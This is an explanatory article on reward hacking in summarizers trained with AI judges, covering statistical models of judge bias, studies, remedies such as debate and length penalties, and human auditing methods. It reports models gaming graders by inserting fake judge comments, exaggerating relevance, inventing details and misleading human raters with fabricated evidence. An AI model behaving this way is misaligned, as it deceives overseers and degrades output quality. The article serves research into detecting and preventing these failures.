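Suppose the quality of a summarizer's summaries has a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The summarizer writes 16 summaries of a post, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

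If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's average score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, which means that on average the winner is 1.25 better than an average summary and the judge overrates it by 1.25. Picking the top score introduces this bias even though the judge's errors average zero over many summaries.

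Stricter selection still improves quality in this example. The best of 1,000 summaries would score about 4.6, and half of that would be quality. Thousands of training steps have a different effect, because the summarizer itself changes. It loses its obvious faults early, and after that its summaries of a given post differ less in quality. The share of the winner's advantage that comes from quality is

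quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 while that of the error stays at 1, this share drops from 50% to 0.25 / 1.25 = 20%.

Training also amplifies the judge's consistent errors. If a judge overrates summaries that end with a question, it does so on every post, and each training step makes such questions more common. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found signs that tricks carry over to new material more easily than skill does. They trained models at Google DeepMind to solve math problems. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, reward on new problems fell much more for a model trained on right answers than for one trained on a judge's approval. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill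 is more specific. If a trick displaces useful content, as when an invented question replaces a real detail, quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and selected or trained outputs to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For outputs chosen as the best of n, the large model's score followed the curve

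d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage.

### Judges that reason can be fooled too

Those reward models output a number without any reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that training could also exploit a judge that works through an answer. Their judge, a small model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assessed eight times whether each solution's final answer was right, and the reward was the share of approvals. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

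The reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The solver learned to claim that problems were flawed, to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that were written as if by the judge. About 90% of solutions contained these fake comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

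To measure hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If the judge approves a right solutions and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong solutions and d right ones, then

MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Suppose 70 of 100 summaries are accurate. Early in training, the judge approves 63 of the accurate summaries and 6 of the 30 inaccurate ones. Later, with 70 of 100 still accurate, it approves 68 of the accurate summaries and 24 of the inaccurate ones. The approval rate has risen from 69% to 92% even though the summaries are no more accurate, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and actual accuracy has dropped from 0.69 to 0.29.

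Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

### What it looks like in a summary

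Extra length is the easiest form of judge-pleasing to notice. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* describes a LinkedIn project that condenses members' records into short profiles. Without a length limit, the summaries grew so fast that the researchers stopped the run early. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but did not stop it. Li and colleagues, who rewarded matching topics, saw summaries reach five times the target length in their first trials.

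Stray symbols in summaries can be an early sign of reward hacking, but developers tend to clean them up and may never see them if the cleanup is automatic. Lee and colleagues noticed that their RLHF and RLAIF summarizers often ended summaries with extra periods or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. They used a program to delete these before raters saw the summaries, which made the comparison fairer.

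Other forms include the RLAIF summarizer's stock closing question, "How do I get over this?", and confident detail like the age that the RLHF summarizer invented for one poster. LinkedIn's summarizer, given a profile that listed only a current job and education, wrote that the member's skills included leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office. The LinkedIn researchers consider this a useful way to fill out sparse profiles, but a reader would assume the member had listed those skills.

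The opposite strategy is to write vague summaries that are unlikely to be wrong. Suppose the reward is the share of claims that the source supports. A summary with nine supported claims and one false one scores 0.9, while "A man has doubts about taking up a sport" scores 1.0. Copying from the source is also safe. Li and colleagues found that an automatic check of factual consistency sometimes scored machine summaries above human-written ones, because the machine summaries largely repeated the source's first paragraph.

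### A reward that paid for exaggeration

The LinkedIn project also shows how a reward can rise at the expense of accuracy and conciseness. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote each summary, and a larger model used the summary and a job posting to predict whether the member would apply. The researchers tried three rewards: one point for a correct prediction, a score based on the larger model's confidence, and a score for ranking several jobs correctly. All three rewards improved on later data held back from training, but the summaries differed in quality, according to grades that OpenAI's o1 assigned and people verified.

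| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

The table compares rewards, not the same summarizer before and after training, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell from its starting level. It does show that a rising reward could accompany worse summaries. Like the math solver with its fake comments, the summarizer trained on confidence wrote text for the grader. In a published example, it called a member "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and added that the relevance score was extremely high.

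The formula explains why exaggeration paid. The confidence reward was

log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

Suppose a member applies to 60% of jobs of a certain kind. A summary that leads the larger model to predict 60% gains 0.41 when the member applies and loses 0.41 otherwise, for an average reward of 0.08. A summary that pushes the prediction to 98% gains or loses 3.89, for an average of 0.78. The researchers also capped gains at 6 and losses at 4, so a near-certain prediction that the member would apply would have had a positive average reward even if the member applied only half the time.

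Using only the first logarithm would remove this incentive, because the honest summary would then average −0.67 and the exaggerated one −1.58. A developer can do this kind of check on paper before training starts.

### Raters can be misled too

Models trained on human feedback can also learn to please their judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. One model read passages averaging 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem,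 to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

People then evaluated outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, for 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged the question-answering model could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. All the evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts.

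| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the first reward, people's verdicts on the trained model's outputs were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that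 passed the evaluators' own tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major problems in the original study's set-up. The reward models never saw the passages. During training, the question-answering model saw only the opening of each passage, which in almost nine cases out of ten was too little to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

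Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that called for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, to above 70%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had hidden the passage deliberately, because raters short of time can't check long articles either.

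The 24-point increases are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They are more informative about summaries of long documents, where raters often haven't read the source. An evaluator that hasn't seen the source, including a judge or reward model, can reward only what sounds right. In the retest, evaluators with access to the source rewarded honest answers.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to protect their judge by training one model as both solver and critic. The model wrote a solution and then a critique of it, limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run, and the judge read both. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise have missed. This is a form of debate, a method AI safety researchers proposed in 2018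 for supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

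The comparison was somewhat uneven because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

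The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. The researchers think this probably happens by default. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for successful criticism, and by late training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critique compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

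Kenton and colleagues name summaries of long documents as a task that needs this kind of help, but they tested only math. One advantage of summaries is that a critic can quote the source and a program can check that the quotation exists. Omissions would be harder to handle, because every summary leaves something out. A critic could always point to an omission, and the judge would have to decide whether it mattered.

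### How other remedies compare

Fresh labels and direct scoring both deal with a stale reward model, but the judge's errors still go into the new labels or scores. The math solver that hacked its judge had learned from direct scoring. Averaging eight verdicts from one judge reduces only its random errors. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one, and the solver hacked that version faster.

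Scoring the output in smaller pieces may not help either. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models that score each step of an argument can suffer severe reward hacking because their scores are noisier. A sentence-by-sentence reward for summaries would need accurate sentence labels to avoid this.

Using several judges reduces systematic errors that they don't share. In the example with 16 summaries, suppose the developer averages the scores of four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that *SynthAVE* found. The variance of the average error falls from 1 to (1 + 3 × 0.36) / 4 = 0.52. The winner's quality rises from 1.25 to 1.43, and the judges overrate it by 0.74 instead of 1.25. If their errors were independent, its quality would be 1.58 and they would overrate it by 0.39. Using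 four judges costs four times as much as using one.

Length penalties are cheap and work well against a single trick. LinkedIn's researchers subtracted 0.00001 × (tokens − 150)² from the reward of any summary longer than 150 tokens. A 200-token summary loses 0.025 and a 500-token one loses 1.2, and length settled at around 150 tokens. Li and colleagues used a separate length reward:

exp(−|length − target| / target)

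This length term is 1 at the target length, 0.61 at half that length and 0.37 at twice it. Unlike LinkedIn's penalty, it also discourages very short summaries, so it offers some protection against vagueness. But a penalty works only against a trick that someone has noticed. LinkedIn's summarizer also began adding ranked lists of jobs the member might like, and the researchers had to add a second penalty for summaries with more than one paragraph.

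Debate is the only one of these remedies that gives the judge new information about the particular output. It is also the most complicated to run, and it still needs a length limit.

### Warning signs

The most important sign is that the training judge's score rises while the score from a held-out judge, or from people, does not. In the example with 16 summaries, the training judge gives the winner 2.5 on average, while a second judge that is equally accurate but makes independent errors gives it 1.25. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second judge gives it 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.0, and the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.5. A small gap is reassuring only if the developer has already tested how often the two judges miss the same flaws.

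The held-out judge must play no part in the reward or in choosing which version of the summarizer to keep. At regular points in training, the developer has the training judge and the held-out judge score summaries of the same documents, then divides each judge's scores by the standard deviation of that judge's scores on the supervised baseline's summaries. If the gap between the two keeps widening, the developer has reason to read the summaries on which the judges differ most, though a constant gap may only reflect different preferences.

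Testing the summarizer on new documents with the same judge is not enough. In the math experiment, the judge's approval also rose on problems the solver had never seen, because the tricks worked there too.

Judges' scores can also diverge for other reasons. When Feng and Jiang trained their shopping summarizer, the score from the judge that had supplied the rewards fell while the other judge's rose. People with access to the source and enough time to use it have to settle such cases. If raters compare 200 pairs of summaries from the current summarizer and an earlier version, the win rate has a margin of error of about seven points, so a sample that size will reveal only a large decline.

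Some signs are cheap to track automatically:

- average length, and the share of summaries that end with the same few words
- stray symbols, counted before any cleanup
- names and numbers that don't appear in the source
- the number of specific facts per summary, which falls as summaries become vague
- phrases about scores, relevance or the judge
- the length of the judge's own explanations

Reading a random sample of summaries can reveal tricks that nobody thought to count. Li and colleagues read 200 summaries and found none that overused topic words to raise the reward. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and they checked for only that trick.

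Inspecting a summarizer's internal activity can't yet replace other ways of detecting that it has learned to please its judge. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and detects flawed programs almost perfectly when the model was deliberately trained to write them. The classifier did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

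If the scores diverge and readers confirm that the summaries are worse, more training with the same judge will probably widen the gap. The developer can return to the last version that both judges and people considered an improvement, then change the reward before continuing. This requires saving versions throughout training.

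## Deciding which judgments people should still make

A developer who relies on an AI judge can usually still afford some human judgments, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand. People can write the judge's criteria, label the pairs the judge is unsure about, or audit a random sample of its labels. They can do the labeling and auditing alone or with help from an AI. Each use catches different errors, so the developer should spend the money where the judge is most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing.

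### Writing the criteria

Setting a criterion has a wider effect than labeling one pair of summaries, because the criterion applies to every pair. For example, OpenAI's first instructions to raters did not mention copying, so collecting more labels under them would not have stopped the summarizer from copying whole sentences.

Two specialists can test draft criteria by applying them independently to the same 50 summaries and then discussing every disagreement. If they interpret a criterion differently, they rewrite it. If they agree with each other but not with the AI judge, the judge is probably misapplying the criterion, and the wording may still need work.

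By 2026, more of the human work behind training data was specialists writing rubrics, and less of it was choosing between two answers. Physicians helped Ye and colleagues write rubrics for medical answers, and legal experts designed the 26-item checklist for lawsuit summaries. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft a guideline for each comparison, stating what a good answer to that request should contain. Annotators then edited the guideline as well as choosing the better answer.

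A specialist's oversight affects more labels when it is in a rubric than when it is in a single rating. If a physician leaves drug interactions out of the rubric, none of the AI judge's labels will account for them. Even the legal experts' checklist left out facts that experts included in most of their own summaries, so someone still has to read finished summaries without a rubric.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

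In confidence-based routing, a developer keeps the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and asks people about the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. Their AI searched the web and produced up to 50 usable verdicts per sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of verdicts that matched it as its confidence.

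| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the majority of raters | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the majority of raters who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain from routing is

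share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

which here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points. People's accuracy on the other cases makes no difference. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little optimistic, although other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

Routing is harder for summaries because the pairs an AI judge is unsure about are often close, and people struggle with those too. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of their hardest pairs. If their errors were independent, each researcher was right about 77% of the time. Sending such pairs to them would then help only if the judge got fewer than about 77% right.

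Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a related method on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using the raters' majority choice as the standard. They first checked whether a judge's confidence could be trusted. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority on 76% of pairs, but the token probability it gave its own choice was off by about 20 points on average, mostly because it was too high. Asking the model to state its confidence worked even worse. When one right verdict and one wrong verdict were picked at random, the right one had the higher token probability 73% of the time and the higher stated confidence 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

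This overconfidence also affects soft labels. A label of 0.95 trains the reward model to predict that preference with near certainty, even if human raters agree with such labels only three times in four.

Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by running the judge five times, each time with five choices from a different rater in the prompt, and averaging the resulting probabilities. This cut the average error in confidence from 20 points to 4. They then used 500 human-labeled pairs to find the lowest confidence at which the judge was still reliable enough. At each possible cutoff, they calculated how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 pairs above a cutoff, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could be as high as about 9%. They lowered the cutoff as long as this upper limit stayed within the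 target.

Judge models of three sizes, tried from cheapest to most expensive, labeled 55.7% of the pairs with a target of 90% agreement. They met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Keeping every verdict to which GPT-4 Turbo assigned at least 90% probability would have covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits.

For 10,000 pairs, this method would leave people about 4,400 to label. At the 2023 rate of $0.67 a label, those labels would cost about $3,000, compared with $6,700 for all 10,000. The guarantee covers only the judge's agreement with raters, so it doesn't rule out errors that the judge and raters share.

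### Eight more tasks, almost no gain

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. In it, 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets, whose tasks included spotting deception, finding unsafe steps in an AI agent's plan and checking facts. Rishub Jain helped lead both projects.

Routing each item to either human raters or Claude Sonnet looked promising. The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always picked the correct source when there was one would have reached 78.0%. People's errors were less correlated with models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with Gemini's (0.60), so people were a more independent check on a model than a second model was.

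Routing achieved very little of that potential accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing. Routing was still 0.3 points worse, on average, than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better for that dataset.

The two studies probably got different results for several reasons. Jain and colleagues had one task and could pick a cutoff that suited it. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules on separate training items, pooled across datasets, and then applied each rule to every kind of task, including two that the training items did not cover. Their confidence measures were also weak. On the same scale as above, where guessing gives 50%, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% and Gemini's 68%. Agreement among the three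 raters, which could have helped decide when to trust people, scored 64%.

The choice of items may also have mattered. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so models made many errors, some of them with high confidence. Sending only low-confidence items to people would miss those errors. The AI in the earlier study was right far more often, and many of its mistakes were in a small group of low-confidence sentences.

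Neither study tested summaries. A developer with one judge and one kind of summary is closer to the first study's situation, and checking a sentence for accuracy resembles checking a claim for faithfulness. But the developer should still set the cutoff on one human-labeled sample and measure the gain on another, to see whether people do better than the judge on the cases they receive.

### Help that leaves the verdict to the rater

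An AI can also help the people who receive the difficult cases. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on low-confidence sentences. Showing raters the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

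Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone, and the two effects roughly canceled out. When raters saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, they did about as well as with no help.

The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% may overstate how much the evidence helped, because the first figure came from raters in the study's first round and the second came from a later round in which some raters had practiced by taking part before. In a still later round, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and routing to them gave 90.3%. Showing these practiced raters the evidence had no measurable benefit, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

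Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help, both of which revealed the AI's answers. One listed three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other split the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about.

| Help given | Raters' accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
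| Partly completed task (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When the model was right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. But overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5%, and raters became much less useful for correcting the model. Seeing alternatives did not protect raters from the AI's errors. On two datasets, when the AI's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

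The researchers did not treat the groups as a controlled experiment, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the help. The assistants also lacked the web search that the models used on two of the datasets. Still, both studies found that people tend to repeat an AI's mistake after seeing its answer. If a developer sends difficult cases to people who have seen the AI's answer, their labels will cost as much as independent judgments but correct fewer errors.

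For summaries, the developer could give raters evidence without a verdict by showing them the source passages relevant to each claim, which a tracing program such as VeriTrail already finds. The developer would record the rater's answer before revealing anything more. A second search for passages that contradict the claim would also help, since a rater who sees only supporting passages will tend to approve it. Nobody in either study tried this. The results with practiced raters suggest that the developer should repeat the comparison from time to time.

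### Choosing which training labels to correct

Routing can also improve the labels that train a summarizer. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be after learning from a given mix of human and AI labels. They used these predictions to decide which comparisons people should label, and the resulting mixes worked better than labels from either source alone.

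*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the reward model to find suspicious labels. GPT-4o first labeled the Reddit summary pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. For every pair, they then subtracted the score of the summary GPT-4o had rejected from the score of the one it had preferred.

Suppose GPT-4o labels summary A as better than summary B in three pairs. In the first, the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap of 1.0 fits the label, so the label stays. In the second, the gap is −0.1, which suggests that the label is doubtful, so a person decides. In the third, the gap is −2.5. The label contradicts a strong pattern in the rest of the data, so the program reverses it without human review. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the AI labels that looked reliable and the human labels, each duplicated several times to give it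 more weight. They repeated this cycle several times.

With human labels for 7% of the pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Spending the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs achieved less than a fifth of that gain. Summarizers trained on the various label sets then competed with a supervised baseline:

| Labels | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 59.2% |
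| GPT-4o, with a random 7% from people | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a selected 7% from people | 62.3% |
| People only | 60.2% |

The set-up favored the method. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's existing human labels. Before the experiment, they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the 20% that did not match its predictions. This made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, and a developer starting without human labels could not do it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, picked the winners. With about 4,000 test posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the method's lead over purely human labels could be due to chance.

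More basically, the method flags labels that don't fit the judge's usual pattern. If the judge regularly prefers summaries with an invented reason, the reward model learns to score them higher too, so these pairs show a wide positive gap, their labels look safe, and no person reviews them. Sending people the doubtful labels mostly catches the judge's scattered mistakes, which do relatively little damage in training, and leaves its consistent ones in place. Xu and colleagues did have people check a few of the labels that looked safest, as a test for gross misunderstandings, but this covered fewer than one in a thousand pairs.

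Human labels can also guide the judge on similar pairs. Liu and colleagues looked for comparisons resembling those that their current reward model got wrong. They then had language models label these, with the most similar human-labeled comparisons in the prompt as examples. The human annotators could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs, which they used to help filter a pool of 40 million. The resulting reward models led seven benchmarks, none specifically about summarization. Fixed examples had lowered PaLM 2's agreement with raters, but examples chosen to match each pair may work better.

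### Auditing a random sample

A random audit gives every pair the same chance of selection, so it finds errors that routing misses because the judge was confident. It can also correct the judge's figures. Suppose a judge compares a new summarizer with an old one on 10,000 pairs and prefers the new one in 62%. The developer has people label a random 400 of these pairs. In that sample, the judge prefers the new summarizer in 63% of pairs and people prefer it in 56%. The judge and the people disagree on 22% of the pairs.

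On the audited pairs, the judge's win rate is 7 points too high. The simplest correction subtracts that from its overall figure:

62% + (56% − 63%) = 55%

To find the standard error, score each audited pair as 1 if only the person prefers the new summarizer, −1 if only the judge does, and 0 if they agree. These scores have a variance of 0.22 − 0.07² = 0.215. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236, so the standard error is

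√(0.215/400 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The 400 human labels alone give a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44/400), or 2.5 points, so adding the 10,000 AI verdicts has barely improved precision. If the disagreement rate were above about 24%, with the same win rates, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

The simple correction gives the judge too much influence. A better estimate starts from the human figure and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the judge's two figures:

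56% + w × (62% − 63%)

The best value of w depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the person's. With the judge preferring the new summarizer in 63% of pairs, the person preferring it in 56%, and the two disagreeing on 22%, only the judge prefers it in 14.5% of pairs, only the person does in 7.5%, and both do in 48.5%. The covariance is 0.485 − 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.132, which gives a correlation of 0.55 and a best weight of about 0.55.

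| Estimate | New summarizer's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 62% | 0.5 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone, 400 pairs | 56% | 2.5 points |
| Judge with the simple correction | 55% | 2.4 points |
| Judge with the best weight | 55.5% | 2.1 points |

The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the new summarizer is probably better than the old one, but by much less than the judge's figure. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 565 human labels, 1.4 times as many as the developer paid for.

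### What more AI verdicts can't buy

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that such a correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts, then even an unlimited supply of AI verdicts is worth no more than multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, the limit is 1 / (1 − 0.55²) = 1.44, so going from 10,000 AI verdicts to a million would raise the benefit from 1.41 to at most 1.44. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen items, no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. For each human label to be worth ten, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

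Their best-known result applies to models that are better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The example doesn't meet that condition, since the judge agrees with people 78% of the time and the new summarizer wins 56%. The factor of 1.4 comes from the correlation alone. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor also stayed below two in nearly every case, except when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model.

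A high agreement rate does not guarantee that an AI judge's labels are useful. If people prefer the new summarizer in 90% of pairs, and the judge picks it at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. But the correlation between their choices is zero, so the judge's labels add nothing to the human ones. Developers who plan to combine the two should therefore report the correlation as well as the agreement rate.

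The auditors' own weaknesses also affect the audit. If they prefer longer summaries, the corrected win rate will include that preference, and a different panel might give a different correction. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, for example, would have given different corrections. Because few pairs are audited, a developer can give auditors more time with the source than ordinary raters get.

Auditors should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. If seeing it led them to accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, in both directions, the measured bias would shrink from 7 points to 3.5. The simple correction would then give 58.5% instead of 55%, and the lower disagreement rate would make this less accurate estimate look more precise.

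### Comparing two judges with fewer labels

An audit can require far fewer human labels when it only compares a new version of a judge with the old one. If both versions choose the same summary from a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so a human label for that pair doesn't help determine which version is better. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a general test of model updates on this idea.

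Suppose the two versions differ on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs. People label 400 of those 1,000 and side with the new version 55% of the time. The new version's agreement with people is then 0.10 × (55 − 45) = 1 point higher over all the pairs, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the developer had instead labeled 400 pairs drawn from the full set, only about 40 would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been about 1.6 points. Matching the first standard error would take ten times as many labels. Labeling only disagreements requires running both versions on every pair, but this costs little at current prices.

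The method also lets another model pick the disagreements that seem most worth checking. To keep the result valid, the developer must decide whether to check a pair before seeing its human label, give every disagreement at least a small chance of selection, and weight the labels to account for those chances. A poor choice of pairs then wastes money but does not invalidate the result, so the developer can use the model to direct human effort without trusting its verdicts.

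### Putting the correction into training

A developer can use an audit to correct training as well as evaluation. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from simply adding AI labels to human ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, point out that mixing does not generally remove the judge's bias. They changed the training loss instead:

loss = judge's labels on the pairs only it labeled + (human labels − judge's labels) on the pairs both labeled

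Each term is the average DPO loss with those labels. The part in brackets is zero for pairs on which the human and the judge agree. When they disagree, training moves toward the human choice and away from the judge's. If people have labeled a fifth of the pairs, each of those pairs counts four times as much as a pair labeled only by the judge, so one corrected mistake offsets about four similar unchecked mistakes. Another weight adjusts for differences between the summaries people labeled and the ones the judge labeled.

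Xia and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts with a small judge deliberately biased toward longer summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels in place of people and also graded the finished summarizers against reference summaries. The small judge matched the target labels only 63% of the time. With target labels for a fifth of the pairs, simple mixing won 71.8% of comparisons and the corrected loss won 74.6%. Using target labels for every pair won 81.6%, so the correction recovered a little over a quarter of the difference between simple mixing and full target labels. The corrected loss also had the higher win rate under a second judge not used in training, 74.1% compared with 71.9%.

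With target labels for only 5% of the pairs, the gain was 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge and 0.4 with the second judge, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The margins of error also leave out differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each summarizer once. The experiment used no human labels, and the judge's bias was simple and known in advance. People disagree with a good judge less often and in less regular ways, so a developer would need to audit enough pairs to find many examples of each kind of error before the correction could teach the summarizer to avoid it.
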